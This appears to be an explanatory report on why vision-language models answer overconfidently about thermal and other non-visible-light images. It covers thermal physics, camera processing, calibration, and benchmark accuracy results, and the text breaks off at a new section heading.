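# Overconfidence in vision-language models on thermal and other non-visible-light images

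## What a thermal image records, and what calibrated confidence means

A vision-language model (VLM), which some papers call a "multimodal large language model", is a program that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers train VLMs mostly on ordinary colour photographs, called RGB images because they are stored as red, green and blue channels. Users also give them images from instruments that record something other than visible light, such as thermal cameras, near-infrared cameras, radar and X-ray scanners. A model can misread such an image and still answer as firmly as when it correctly describes a photograph. A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right. Overconfidence matters wherever people act on those answers. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of about 55,000 questions on thermal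 images, lists search and rescue, industrial fault detection and non-contact medical screening among the uses of thermal imaging.

*Enhanced Vision-Language Models for Diverse Sensor Understanding* (Chung, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a VLM misreading a thermal image. The model correctly identified the source as a thermal camera but attributed the image's brightness to reflected sunlight. That would be a sensible explanation for a photograph, but the brightness in the thermal image came from emitted heat.

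### What reaches the camera

Every object above absolute zero emits infrared radiation, and hotter objects emit more. A photograph shows light that a scene reflects. *Infrared Thermography for Temperature Measurement and Non-Destructive Testing* (Usamentiaga, Venegas and colleagues, 2014) explains that a thermal camera instead records radiation the scene itself emits, so the camera works in the dark. The wavelength of strongest emission, in metres, is 0.0029 divided by the temperature in kelvins. For a room at 20 °C, this is about 10 micrometres (µm), so thermal cameras for everyday temperatures work in the long-wave band from 8 to 14 µm.

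Near-infrared lies just beyond red, from about 0.8 to 1.7 µm, and objects at room temperature emit almost nothing in that band. A near-infrared camera records reflected light from the sun or a lamp, so its images do not show temperature. Near-infrared and thermal images are both called "infrared images", so anyone reading a test result on "infrared" images has to check which band the camera used. Materials also behave differently from one band to the next. Ordinary glass is opaque to long-wave infrared, so thermal cameras have lenses of germanium or zinc selenide (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, *The Heat is On*). For the same reason, a thermal image shows a blank pane where a photograph would show the room behind a window.

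Temperature alone does not fix how bright a surface looks. The emissivity of a surface, ε, is the radiation it emits divided by the radiation that an ideal emitter, a blackbody, would emit at the same temperature. It lies between 0 and 1. An opaque surface reflects the share 1 − ε of whatever falls on it, so a poor emitter is a good mirror for the heat of its surroundings. At short range, where the air adds little, the camera receives the sum of the two parts. If the camera treats that sum as the output of a blackbody, it arrives at an apparent temperature A, given by

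A⁴ = ε × T⁴ + (1 − ε) × R⁴

where T is the temperature of the object and R that of its surroundings, all in kelvins. The fourth powers come from the Stefan–Boltzmann law for the total radiation of a blackbody.

If a piece of polished metal with an assumed emissivity of 0.1 is at 80 °C (353 K) in a room at 20 °C (293 K), then A⁴ = 0.1 × 353⁴ + 0.9 × 293⁴, and its apparent temperature A is about 301 K, or 28 °C. An emissivity of 0.1 is reasonable for a very shiny metal, since Usamentiaga and colleagues give about 0.37 for polished steel strip and a reflectivity of 95% for a gold coating, which implies an emissivity of 0.05. About four fifths of the radiation that reaches the camera comes from the room, so metal hot enough to burn a hand looks only slightly warmer than the wall behind it. If the same piece is painted so that its emissivity rises to 0.95, it appears to be at about 78 °C.

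A real camera responds only within its own band, so its reading would differ a little from these figures. Narayanan, Ramanagopal and Narasimhan (2025), in *Dual Band Thermal Videography*, treat the response as nearly linear around room temperature, and a linear response would put the metal at 26 °C. According to *Review of Cutting Temperature Measurement Methods*, the apparent temperature of a glossy surface generally approaches the ambient temperature, so the object seems colder in a cold room and hotter in a hot one.

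A technician who knows the emissivity can run the formula backwards and recover the 80 °C, but on shiny surfaces a small error in emissivity changes the result a lot. Entering 0.15 instead of 0.1 gives about 63 °C, while the same 0.05 error on the painted piece changes the result by less than 3 °C. This is why thermographers often stick electrical tape of known emissivity on the metal, or paint it, before they trust a reading.

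Someone with only a thermal image has one measured value per pixel and three unknowns: the object's temperature, its emissivity and the temperature of whatever it reflects. Narayanan and colleagues say that separating emitted from reflected radiation is under-determined, even with two wavebands, without some prior knowledge of the emissivity. They find it harder near room temperature, where the two parts are of similar size. Their solution needs video, because it relies on objects warming and cooling smoothly while reflections change abruptly. This difference, which a single still image cannot show, let them separate the slow heating of a coffee pot from the reflections of people moving near it.

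Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal computational thermal imaging overcoming the ghosting effect*, reach a similar conclusion about faces, which look like blank silhouettes in ordinary thermal images. They show that infinitely many combinations of temperature, emissivity and surface texture produce the same signal once the camera has added all wavelengths together. Sharpening the contrast of the ordinary image did not bring the lost detail back. They recovered the facial expressions by measuring many narrow wavelength bands separately and assuming that emissivity varies smoothly from one to the next. Google's MediaPipe software could then fit a mesh of 468 points to the recovered faces, while on the ordinary thermal images the fit failed or drifted.

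### From sensor values to colours

The sensor typically distinguishes 16,384 levels (14 bits), but the picture that people and models receive usually has 256 per channel (8 bits). *Thermal Chameleon* (2024) reviews several ways to do this conversion. In the simplest, the camera sets a lowest and a highest value and spreads the grey levels evenly between them. Most cameras can reset these limits for every frame, which is called automatic gain. The camera maker FLIR explains in *Achieving a good thermal image* that automatic mode keeps adjusting the range for the best presentation, and that the scale on the screen shows the current limits.

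*Spatio-temporal Characterization of Thermal Fluctuations in a Non-turbulent Rayleigh-Bénard Convection* (2019), a fluid physics paper, gives the formula for getting back from a grey level to a temperature:

temperature = lowest + (highest − lowest) × grey level / 255

If the coldest point in view is at 20 °C and the hottest is at 40 °C, skin at 34 °C has a grey level of about 179, which is fairly light. If a hot engine at 120 °C then comes into view, the range widens to 20–120 °C and the same skin drops to level 36, close to black. Level 128 means 30 °C in the first frame and 70 °C in the second. Das, Matthies and Daftry (2020) stress in *Online Photometric Calibration of Automatic Gain Thermal Infrared Cameras* that when another object enters the scene, it changes how an object appears in the rescaled image but not the object's measured value.

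Contrast is as unreliable as brightness. *Smoothness-based Edge Detection using Low-SNR Camera for Robot Navigation* (2017) uses a camera with a fixed raw step of 0.01 °C per level and compares a frame that spans 11.25 °C with one that spans 1.32 °C. If both frames are stretched over the full grey scale, an equally visible edge represents a temperature difference more than eight times larger in the first than in the second.

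Some cameras also equalise the image, redistributing the grey levels to bring out detail. Equal steps of grey then no longer correspond to equal steps of temperature, and the formula above fails. Bhupathiraju and colleagues exploited a weakness in this process to attack the thermal cameras of self-driving cars. They showed that one warm object can change how the rest of the scene appears. A heat lamp in the right place made pedestrians fade in the processed image, and the mean average precision of pedestrian detectors, a standard accuracy score, fell by up to 50%. The study did not test VLMs or measure confidence.

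The last step is the palette, which assigns a grey or a false colour to each value. In the common White Hot palette, warm objects are white and cool ones black. In the Arctic palette, warm objects are golden and colder ones blue, according to FLIR's *Picking a Thermal Color Palette*. Switching palettes changes how the scene looks but not the temperature data, as the company points out in *Developing preferences for different thermal palettes allows confident decision-making when it counts*. A colour bar beside the image pairs colours with temperatures, which lets a reader undo the palette and the gain. Without it, or some other record of the limits, nobody can read an absolute temperature from the image. Even with a colour bar, the reader gets only the temperature that the camera calculated, which for the polished metal may be 28 °C.

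Shrivastava and colleagues report that public datasets mostly contain these finished pictures without the temperature values, and they test VLMs on the same kind of picture. The model therefore receives an image without material properties and often without a scale.

### The model and its confidence

*Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) describes a common template in which an image encoder turns small patches of the picture into lists of numbers. A connector, called a "projector" in *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then uses the converted lists and the question to generate the answer one word or word fragment at a time.

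This design has no step that converts colours into temperatures. A white patch enters the encoder in the same form whether it is snow in a photograph or a hot pipe in the White Hot palette, so the difference in meaning has to come from training or from the question. The design also has nothing that forces the model to word its answer more tentatively when the type of image is unfamiliar.

Tone is hard to test, so researchers work with a number. Confidence is the probability of being right that a model states, or that a tester computes from its outputs. A model is calibrated if, for every value p,

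P(right given confidence p) = p

If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A model is overconfident if the share of right answers is lower than its confidence. Calibration describes a group of answers rather than any single answer, so it depends on which images are in the group.

A VLM might be right on 90% of photographs and 60% of thermal images, but express 90% confidence on both. It is calibrated at that level on photographs, but a user who trusts the 90% on thermal images expects 10 errors in 100 readings and gets 40. An average over mixed images can hide this. If a test set holds 950 photographs and 50 thermal images, the model answers 885 of the 1,000 correctly, and its confidence looks only 1.5 percentage points too high. Lowering the confidence to 60% for every thermal image would restore calibration there, but the user still couldn't tell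 which 40 of the 100 readings were wrong.

Researchers have studied models' accuracy on thermal images far more than their confidence. Shrivastava and colleagues and Chung and colleagues both built benchmarks that score whether answers are right. These scores provide the accuracy figure, the 60% in the example, but don't measure the model's confidence.

"Calibration" has two meanings in this field. Camera engineers use it for finding the rule that turns a camera's output into a temperature, which *Simultaneous temperature estimation and nonuniformity correction from multiple frames* (2023) calls "thermal calibration". This report calls that "radiometric calibration" and uses "calibration" alone to refer to confidence. A model can be badly calibrated even if its images come from a camera with flawless radiometric calibration.

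"Temperature" can mean the warmth of the scene, in degrees. The word also appears in two terms unrelated to heat. Sampling temperature is a setting that makes a language model's choice of words more or less random. In temperature scaling, a tester corrects the model's confidence by dividing its output scores by one number, fitted on questions with known answers.

### Uncertainty in the model and uncertainty in the image

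The VLM that explained brightness as sunlight lacked knowledge that more or better training could supply. Statisticians call uncertainty from this kind of gap epistemic uncertainty. In the polished metal example, bare metal at 80 °C produces the same grey level as a painted surface at 28 °C. If nothing else in the frame shows the material, no amount of training on such images will let a model tell the two apart. Uncertainty that comes from information missing in the image is called aleatoric uncertainty.

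How ambiguous a thermal image is depends on what other information is available. A reader who recognises the outline of a steel kettle has reason to suspect a shiny surface and distrust the cool reading, and a model might learn to do the same. A note of the emissivity would reduce the ambiguity further, as would a second waveband combined with video. To judge whether an error was avoidable, a tester therefore needs to know what information the model had, as well as how it was trained.

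This distinction limits how confident a good model should be. Suppose that in some collection, seven of every ten patches with this grey level are painted surfaces near 28 °C and three are hot bare metal. Given only the patch, the best possible reader answers "cool" with 70% confidence and is wrong three times in ten. Further training cannot raise accuracy on these patches above 70%, so a model that reports 95% confidence on them is overconfident. If someone is about to touch the surface, the more useful answer is that the image does not show whether it is hot.

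## Establishing how often the readings are wrong

To judge whether a model is overconfident, a tester first needs to know how often it is right. The scores in this section come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images and questions with known answers. The scores measure accuracy, not confidence, and they vary with the type of image, the kind of question, and the required answer format.

### Recognising a thermal image and reading it

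ThermEval, published by Shrivastava and colleagues in February 2026, has the most detailed results on thermal images. Its 55,895 questions cover seven tasks, roughly in order of difficulty. The model has to tell thermal images from photographs, recognise thermal images in different palettes, count people, read the colour bar, compare temperatures, estimate temperatures, and estimate them at set distances from the camera.

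The images for the first three tasks come from two public collections of street scenes. Those collections contain no temperature data, so Shrivastava and colleagues took about 1,000 thermal images of their own. These show 35 adults in offices, parks and similar places, and the camera stored a temperature for every pixel. Three annotators outlined each person's forehead, nose and chest, and the correct answer for each body part is the average stored temperature inside its outline. The benchmark thus tests whether a model can recover the camera's reading from the picture, even if that reading was inaccurate.

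The study covers 25 models. Most are open, meaning anyone can download their weights, and four are versions of Google's closed model Gemini. The figures below exclude one model that had extra training on the benchmark's own questions.

Recognising a thermal image was easy. The 8-billion-parameter version of the open model InternVL 3 (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts) scored 100% after rounding on both street collections. Humans scored 97% and 98%, and the paper attributes their occasional errors to noise in the annotations. Most of the newer open models also read both ends of the colour bar without error, but the same InternVL model sometimes dropped the decimal point, turning 33.5 °C into 335 °C, and a model called MiniCPM sometimes added 200 degrees to the value on the scale. The paper gives no Gemini scores for these early tasks.

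The models had more trouble when they had to use the temperatures. The first two rows of the table give the share of right answers. The other rows give the average size of the error, so lower is better.

| Task | Questions | Best open model | Gemini 3 Pro | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say which of two people has the hotter forehead, nose or chest | 155 | 61% | 74% | 84% |
| Rank one person's forehead, nose and chest by temperature | 381 | 53% | 61% | 54% |
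| Temperature at given coordinates | 2,400 | 2.60 °C | 1.94 °C | not reported |
| Temperature at a marked point | 2,400 | 2.88 °C | 1.86 °C | 2.73 °C |
| Temperature of a body part | 713 | 1.51 °C | 1.47 °C | 2.04 °C |
| Body part, 2 ft from the camera | 695 | 0.89 °C | 1.00 °C | 1.23 °C |
| Body part, 6 ft from the camera | 426 | 0.89 °C | 0.74 °C | 1.20 °C |
| Body part, 10 ft from the camera | 333 | 0.76 °C | 0.90 °C | 1.22 °C |

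To compare two people, the model has to answer "left" or "right", so guessing would score about 50%. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the open models scored between 37% and 61%. With only 155 questions, guessing would score between 42% and 58% about 95% of the time. Only one open model, Llama 3.2, scored above that range. Gemini 3 Pro scored 74%, with a margin of error of about seven points either way, so it did clearly better than guessing and probably worse than humans, who scored 84%.

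In the marked-point task, a ring and an arrow mark one pixel, and the model gives the temperature there to one decimal place. Gemini 3 Pro was off by 1.86 °C on average and humans by 2.73 °C. No open model matched the humans on this task. Several matched them when reading body parts, but skin temperatures vary little in these images, so even a fixed guess such as 37 °C may be close.

The abstract's conclusion that models "consistently fail at temperature-grounded reasoning" fairly describes most open models comparing two people, but the paper's table doesn't support it for Gemini 3 Pro. That model had a smaller average error than humans on every estimation task with a human score, and it was also better at ranking body parts. The comparison with humans is rough, because the paper does not explain who the human readers were or how their answers were collected. Humans also scored only 54% on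 the ranking task, so matching them does not always require high accuracy.

A model can read false-colour pictures better than humans and still be too inaccurate for a given job. Shrivastava and colleagues regard errors of 1–2 °C as unacceptable for fever screening and industrial monitoring. Gemini 3 Pro's average error on body parts, 1.47 °C, is within that range.

Counting people was difficult for both models and humans. On the more crowded of the two street collections, the 38-billion-parameter version of InternVL 3 was off by an average of 2.93 people per image, compared with 1.73 for humans. The model's average signed error was −2.91, so nearly all of its error came from undercounting. For a rescue team, this is worse than overcounting because it means missing people who are there.

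Of the 55,895 questions, 40,000 come from the three tasks on recognition and counting, while about 7,500, or 13%, involve comparing or estimating temperatures. An average over all the questions would therefore mostly measure whether a model can recognise a thermal image and count the people in it. Small differences between models don't mean much. On telling thermal images from photographs in one street collection, Qwen-VL 2.5 scores 99% in the paper's main results but 71% in a separate comparison of prompts.

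These figures also go out of date quickly. The average error at the marked point was 3.26 °C for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.86 °C for Gemini 3 Pro, one generation later. The code and images are public, so anyone can run the test on newer models.

### Broader questions about infrared scenes

ThermEval focuses on people and temperatures. *IF-Bench* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range, with 680 questions about 499 infrared images from 23 collections. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The questions test ten skills, including naming the type of scene, locating an object, counting, finding the hottest area and suggesting why something is warm.

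A large VLM drafted most of the questions and human reviewers corrected them, with infrared specialists doing the final round. The reviewers discarded most of the initial 4,628 questions, including any whose answer they could not reliably infer from the image. Zhang and colleagues asked every question with the options in four different orders, so that a model could not benefit from a habit such as choosing option A. They did this in both English and Chinese and averaged the eight results for each question.

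ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Vision-1.6 scored highest of more than 40 models, at 84.2%. The best open model, the 241-billion-parameter version of InternVL 3.5, scored 83.9%, and the weakest model tested scored 43.0%. Larger models generally did better, but the newer Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters scored 78.8%, slightly ahead of the older Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion.

The averages hide large differences between skills. Doubao-Seed-Vision-1.6 identified the type of scene in 92.3% of cases but counted objects correctly in only 63.2%. It scored 68.5% on spatial relations between objects. No model scored much above 70% on either counting or spatial relations. Someone who trusts a model because it describes an infrared scene well could easily accept a wrong count of the people in it.

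Scores also differed between the two skills that concern heat. Doubao-Seed-Vision-1.6 correctly answered 96.6% of the questions about the likely cause of a thermal pattern, but only 78.6% of those about the pattern itself, such as which area is hottest. It seems strange that explaining a pattern should be easier than identifying it, and one possible reason is that models can infer the cause from the answer options. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL only an artificial colour photograph generated from the infrared image. The conversion loses the thermal information, yet the model still answered 77.8% of the questions about causes correctly, compared with 88.6% when it was given the infrared image. On questions about the pattern itself, its score fell from 58.9% to 50.0%.

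Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Across 14 pairs of models with and without this "thinking" mode, the mode raised the average score by only 0.34 points. Scores on the two heat-related skills rose by more than four points each, but the score for locating objects fell by 4.9 points.

All of these results pool scores across the 23 collections of "infrared" images and don't give a separate accuracy for any one waveband. This matters to a user whose camera records reflected near-infrared light rather than heat.

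### An earlier yes/no test

*RGB-Th-Bench* (Moshtaghi, Khajavi and Pajarinen, March 2025), which came before both of these benchmarks, tested 19 models on pairs of images, each a photograph and a thermal image of the same scene. The scenes are mostly in homes and industrial buildings, where the thermal image might reveal poor insulation, a leak or an overheating part. The models are now old, but the scoring method is still useful.

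There are only 29 pairs, with 56 yes/no questions on each, or 1,624 in total. Half of the questions come with the photograph alone and test seven ordinary skills, such as counting. The other half come with both images and test seven thermal skills, such as finding the warmest area. Each skill has four questions per pair.

Moshtaghi and colleagues score the answers in two ways. Question-level accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, and guessing gives 50%. For skill-level accuracy, the model passes a skill on a pair only if it gets all four questions right, which has a 6.25% chance (0.5⁴) of happening by guessing.

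One set of questions about the palette shows the difference. GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, was asked whether a sequence of colours ran correctly from cold to hot. It answered "yes" to three different sequences, at most one of which could be right. One of those answers was correct, as was its answer to a fourth question about the colour bar, so it scored two out of four at question level. It failed at skill level, and that result describes the model better because it had accepted three incompatible palettes.

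GPT-4o scored 84.1% at question level and 56.2% at skill level on photographs alone, but only 60.9% and 13.8% with the thermal images. Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters did best on the thermal half, at 67.3% and 17.2%.

If GPT-4o had a 60.9% chance of getting each thermal question right, independently of the others, it would get all four questions in a group right 13.7% of the time. Its actual skill-level score was almost exactly that, so there is little sign that it had mastered some skills and lacked others. On photographs, the same calculation gives 50.0%, and the actual score was six points higher. Its right answers there were somewhat more concentrated in particular groups, but part of the difference may be chance because each half has only 203 groups.

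The model also sees the photograph when it answers questions in the thermal half, so a right answer there doesn't prove that it read the thermal image. To answer a question about a copper pipe, for instance, the model must first find the pipe, and the photograph helps with that. Moshtaghi and colleagues conclude that a model's skill with photographs limits how well it can do on the pairs.

### Depth, X-ray and radar images

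The benchmark by Chung and colleagues allows a comparison across sensors. It has 10,160 multiple-choice questions on 6,791 images: thermal images, X-rays of bodies and luggage, and depth images, in which brightness or colour represents distance from the camera. The ten models tested date from 2024 or earlier. One of them, GPT-4o, also drafted the questions, which could have worked in its favour, although human reviewers checked every question.

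GPT-4o chose the right general description for 84.4% of thermal images, 90.2% of depth images and 90.6% of X-ray images. On questions about what the sensor has recorded, such as what a sudden change from dark to light means physically, it scored 79.3% for X-ray images, 69.7% for thermal and 33.6% for depth. A model can evidently recognise the objects in a depth image without understanding what its shades stand for.

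Most of the other models also did worst on depth images in this group of questions, and most did better on X-ray than on thermal images. A single accuracy figure for all non-visible-light images would therefore be of little use to someone who works with only one type of sensor.

Chung and colleagues also gave 45 of the questions, 15 for each sensor, to 20 people recruited online. The participants answered 95.1% correctly on average, and GPT-4o answered 73.3%. With so few questions, GPT-4o's figure could easily be off by 13 points in either direction, but even 13 points higher it would be well below the human score.

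In one example, a thermal image showed a dark mark on a table where a cup had stood, and the user asked a model called Phantom-7B why the mark remained. The model answered that it was due to adhesion, because particles in many inks stick to surfaces. The mark was actually a trace of the cup's temperature, but the user could not have told from the wording of the explanation that it was wrong.

Radar images look even less like photographs. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), usually carried by a satellite or aircraft, sends microwave pulses to the ground and builds an image from the echoes. It works at night and through cloud, but its images contain grainy noise and geometric distortions. *SARLANG-1M* (Wei, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) contains 118,331 radar images from more than 59 cities, with over 1.1 million captions and question–answer pairs.

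Some of the radar images come with an ordinary aerial or satellite photograph of the same place, so comparing the two can separate the effect of the sensor from the difficulty of the scene. In one such case, the model LLaVA-1.5 found water in the photograph but not in the radar image. In another, it captioned a radar image of a residential area as a person's hand.

Wei and colleagues report that training on their data improved accuracy on the radar questions by 40.22%, with GPT-4 judging the answers. Accuracy before training was therefore below 60% if the figure means percentage points, or at most about 71% if it means a relative improvement.

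For the paired images, GPT-4o wrote the answer key's descriptions from the photograph, and Wei and colleagues then applied them to the radar image. Reviewers removed references to colour and other details that radar images do not show. If they missed any, the benchmark would mark a model wrong for failing to report them.

### What the answer format hides

A score depends on the form of the answer as well as on what the model knows. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly among n options on the rest. Its score s is then

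s = k + (1 − k) / n

A model that knows half the answers scores 75% on yes/no questions and 62.5% on questions with four options. If it has to produce the answer itself and almost never guesses correctly, it scores about 50%. To estimate what lies behind a score, a tester can solve the formula for k:

k = (s − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

Corrected for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro's 74% on the comparison of two people becomes 48%, and the human score of 84% becomes 68%. Qwen2.5-VL's 67.3% on the yes/no questions about thermal images falls to about 35%, and the 63.2% for counting in the four-option test falls to about 51%.

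These corrections are rough because models don't guess evenly. They can rule out an implausible option, which raises the score, or favor a plausible wrong one, which lowers it. Still, the formula shows why a tester can't apply an accuracy figure from one question format to another. If a model is 75% confident in its yes/no answers and gets 75% of them right, it is calibrated on those questions. The same confidence would be far too high for a user who asks open questions and gets right answers half the time.

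A model can also earn points by giving the same answer every time. In the first ThermEval task, half of the images are thermal and half are photographs. ChartGemma, a chart-reading model, scored exactly 50% on that task and 0% on the second, which contains only thermal images. A model that always answered "RGB" would get the same scores. Shrivastava and colleagues found that BLIP-2 labels every image as thermal, which gave it 43% and 53% on the two collections in the first task, but 93% and 98% in the second. On the second task alone, BLIP-2 would look better than several models that can tell the two types of image apart.

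Something similar may have happened in the comparison of two people, where five models all scored 39%. They would get that score if each gave the same one-word answer every time and that answer was right in 39% of cases. A model that always gave the other answer would then score 61%, which is Llama 3.2's score and the best of any open model. A tester can't tell from the scores alone whether Llama 3.2 did this, but can find out by counting how often it answers "left".

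Open numerical answers make lucky guesses less likely, but a temperature estimate isn't simply right or wrong, and an average error doesn't show how often the model is wrong. Two models can have the same average error of 1.86 °C if one misses every reading by 1.86 °C and the other gets 90 of 100 readings exactly right but misses the other ten by 18.6 °C. If the user can accept an error of up to 1 °C, the first model is never right and the second is right 90% of the time.

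Gemini 3 Pro is between these extremes. Its root mean square error at the marked point, a measure that gives large errors more weight, is 2.77 °C, so some of its readings must be much further off than the average. To compare its accuracy with its confidence, a tester has to choose a tolerance and then count the readings within it.

None of these formats encourages a model to admit that it can't tell. The ThermEval prompts require a single word or number, and Zhang and colleagues instruct models to output only the correct answer. Moshtaghi and colleagues ask for "yes" or "no" without any explanation. When GPT-4o refused to answer 28 of their questions because of content moderation, they counted the refusals as failures. The same rule would also fail a model that honestly answered "the image does not show this". On 100 yes/no questions that it can't answer, a model would score about 50 points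 by guessing and none by declining.

Hedges can also disappear when a tester processes the answers. Shrivastava et al. and Zhang et al. both use a second language model to extract the answer when a reply doesn't have the required form. In the ThermEval study, its extractions agreed with those of human checkers about 98–99% of the time, so the method is sound for measuring accuracy. But it reduces a reply such as "probably the person on the left, though the difference is small" to "left", which counts the same as a firm answer.

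The reviewers of IF-Bench removed questions that couldn't be answered reliably from the image, so its scores barely measure how models handle cases like the bare metal and the painted surface that look equally warm. Removing these questions makes the test of accuracy fairer, but users do ask them, and a firm answer does the most damage there.

### Whether the benchmarks record confidence

ThermEval, IF-Bench and RGB-Th-Bench do not measure how confident models are in their answers. Shrivastava and colleagues run each question once and record the answer, without asking the model how sure it is or computing a probability from its outputs. Moshtaghi and colleagues record only the model's "yes" or "no". For radar, Wei and colleagues mainly report how closely captions match a reference text and whether answers are correct.

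Chung and colleagues come closest to measuring calibration. They tracked the probabilities that a model assigned to right and wrong answers while they trained it on sensor images. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the wrong answers remained more probable than the right ones. This shows which answers the model was more likely to give, but to measure calibration, they would have had to group the answers by probability and check what share of each group was right.

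The eight attempts per question in IF-Bench could provide a rough sign of confidence, since a model that changes its answer when the options are reordered is presumably less sure of it. But Zhang and colleagues publish only the averages. A model that gets half of the questions right on all eight attempts and the other half wrong every time would score 50%, the same as a model that gets every question right on four attempts out of eight.

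## Tracing what a wrong reading rests on

A model that gives 37 °C for a forehead at 33 °C may have misread the colour bar, or it may have given the usual human body temperature without using the image. An accuracy score does not distinguish these errors, although the second would recur on every patient with a fever. To tell them apart, a tester can keep the question fixed and show the image in another palette, remove it or replace it. It also helps to compare the model's score with the score from giving the same answer for every image.

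### Why an unfamiliar image need not cause hesitation

Many VLMs use an image encoder like CLIP's. CLIP is an OpenAI model trained to convert a photograph and its caption into similar lists of numbers. According to *TMT* (2026), CLIP-style models perform worse on infrared images because they learned mostly from visible-light ones. *T-CLIP* (2026) calls this a "thermal perception gap" and gives lane markings as an example. CLIP's text encoder links lane markings with words such as "white" and "yellow", but in a thermal image they stand out because of their emissivity.

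An encoder returns a list of numbers for any picture, however strange, and the language model's training gives it little reason to hesitate over one. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, analyse what standard training rewards. The model sees an image, a question and the right answer, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that answer. They prove that the best model that ignores the image has a loss only this much higher than the best model overall:

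extra loss = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

H is entropy, which measures how uncertain the answer remains once the items after the bar are known. Suppose the image always determines the answer to a yes/no question. If "yes" and "no" are equally common in the training data, ignoring the image leaves 1 bit of uncertainty per question. If 99% of the answers are "yes", it leaves only 0.08 bits.

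Training questions whose answers are nearly all "yes" can make a model overconfident. If 99% of the answers are "yes", a model that answers "yes" with 99% confidence, whatever the image, is calibrated on those questions. On a set of thermal images where half of the right answers are "no", it would still be 99% confident but would be right only half the time. The loss rewards calibrated probabilities only on the kinds of image in the training set.

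Ahmed and colleagues add that training data contain no blank or mismatched images, so a model never learns during training to decline when it gets one. They suppose that the model instead assumes the image that the question makes most likely and answers about that image.

The result about the loss is a mathematical proof, and other researchers have measured the drop in performance on infrared images. The rest of the account is inference. CLIP doesn't write answers, and Ahmed and colleagues tested blank and mismatched images, in domains ranging from chest X-rays to documents and video frames. A thermal image is neither blank nor mismatched. A VLM may well treat it as the photograph it most resembles, which would explain why the model in Chung and colleagues' example attributed heat to sunlight, but these results don't show that VLMs do this.

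### Changing the palette

Raw thermal data have one value per pixel, but CLIP-style models expect three colour channels, so someone has to choose a palette to convert the data. *Vision-Language Models for Infrared Industrial Sensing in Additive Manufacturing Scene Description* (2025) uses greyscale, magma (black through purple and orange to pale yellow) and viridis (purple through green to yellow). A model that relies on the heat pattern should give the same answer whichever palette is used, because the palette doesn't change the pattern.

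For ThermEval, Shrivastava and colleagues rendered 1,000 thermal images from each of their two street collections in five palettes and asked vision-language models whether each was thermal or RGB. The table shows the share of correct answers for five of the models on one collection.

| Model | Grey | Magma | Viridis | Spring | Summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 23% | 98% | 66% | 13% | 20% |
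| Phi-3 | 26% | 98% | 94% | 87% | 91% |
| IDEFICS-3 | 96% | 100% | 99% | 65% | 85% |
| InternVL 3, 14 billion parameters | 90% | 99% | 91% | 97% | 80% |
| InternVL 3, 38 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that several models rely on simple colour statistics. They describe the magma and viridis palettes as easier than spring (pink to yellow) and summer (green to yellow). Phi-3, however, did worst on plain grey, perhaps because a grey thermal image resembles a black-and-white photograph. The largest InternVL model made almost no errors in any palette.

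This experiment measured accuracy at recognising thermal images and did not test whether temperature readings or confidence change with the palette. A tester can check the readings by rendering the same data in several palettes, each with its own colour bar, and comparing the temperatures the model reports. Reversing the grey scale, so that hot areas are black, is especially informative because a model that equates brightness with heat will name the coldest area as the hottest. If the new palette only makes small differences harder to see, the errors should be scattered instead of reversed.

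### Comparing with a constant answer

Shrivastava and colleagues report that MiniCPM and the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL 3 sometimes gave a fixed temperature for a body part, such as 37 °C, regardless of the thermal image. The same InternVL model often answered 11 when it could not count the people in view.

The published errors suggest that the second habit affected few images. On the less crowded street collection, the model's average absolute error was 0.64 people and its average signed error was −0.21, so overcounts added only about 0.2 people per image. These images seem to hold about three people on average, so an answer of 11 is about eight too high. The model can therefore have given that answer on no more than about 3% of the images.

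Fixed answers are harder to detect in the temperature tasks, where they can score well. ChartGemma was at chance in telling thermal images from photographs, yet its average error for body parts at 2 ft was 1.20 °C, compared with 1.23 °C for humans. The paper gives no score for a constant guess on these tasks, but its other figures allow a partial check. If a model always gives the same value c, then

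average signed error = c − average true temperature

ChartGemma's average signed error at 2 ft was −0.66 °C. If it had always answered 37 °C, the true temperatures would have averaged 37.7 °C, which is implausibly warm for the surface of foreheads, noses and chests. The paper's example of a body-part reading is about 32.2 °C. A constant guess of 37 °C therefore doesn't explain the result, but a lower constant, such as 33 °C, still could. So could a guess between the temperatures at the two ends of the colour bar, which ChartGemma reads almost perfectly.

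The explanation that the model guesses body temperature fits LLaVA-1.5 better. At 10 ft, its average absolute error and average signed error were both 5.52 °C, so practically every answer was too high. If it always answered 37 °C, the true temperatures averaged about 31.5 °C, which is reasonable for skin.

A similar calculation gives a rough baseline for the harder task of reading a marked point. BLIP-2's answers were too low by 31.34 °C on average, and its errors had a standard deviation of 3.35 °C. A model could get this result by giving nearly the same small number every time. The true temperatures would then also have a standard deviation of 3.35 °C, and always guessing their average would give a root mean square error of 3.35 °C. If BLIP-2's answers instead varied at random, the true temperatures would vary less, and this fixed guess would have an even smaller error.

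Gemini 3 Pro (2.77 °C) and Gemini 3 Flash (3.00 °C) beat that figure. No open model did without extra training on the benchmark. The closest was a version of Qwen-VL 2.5, at 3.84 °C. Since the dataset includes the true temperatures, a tester can replace this estimate with an exact figure.

Someone who saw only one answer at a time could not tell that a model was falling back on a default answer. Shrivastava and colleagues did not measure how confident the models were when they did this.

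### Removing the image

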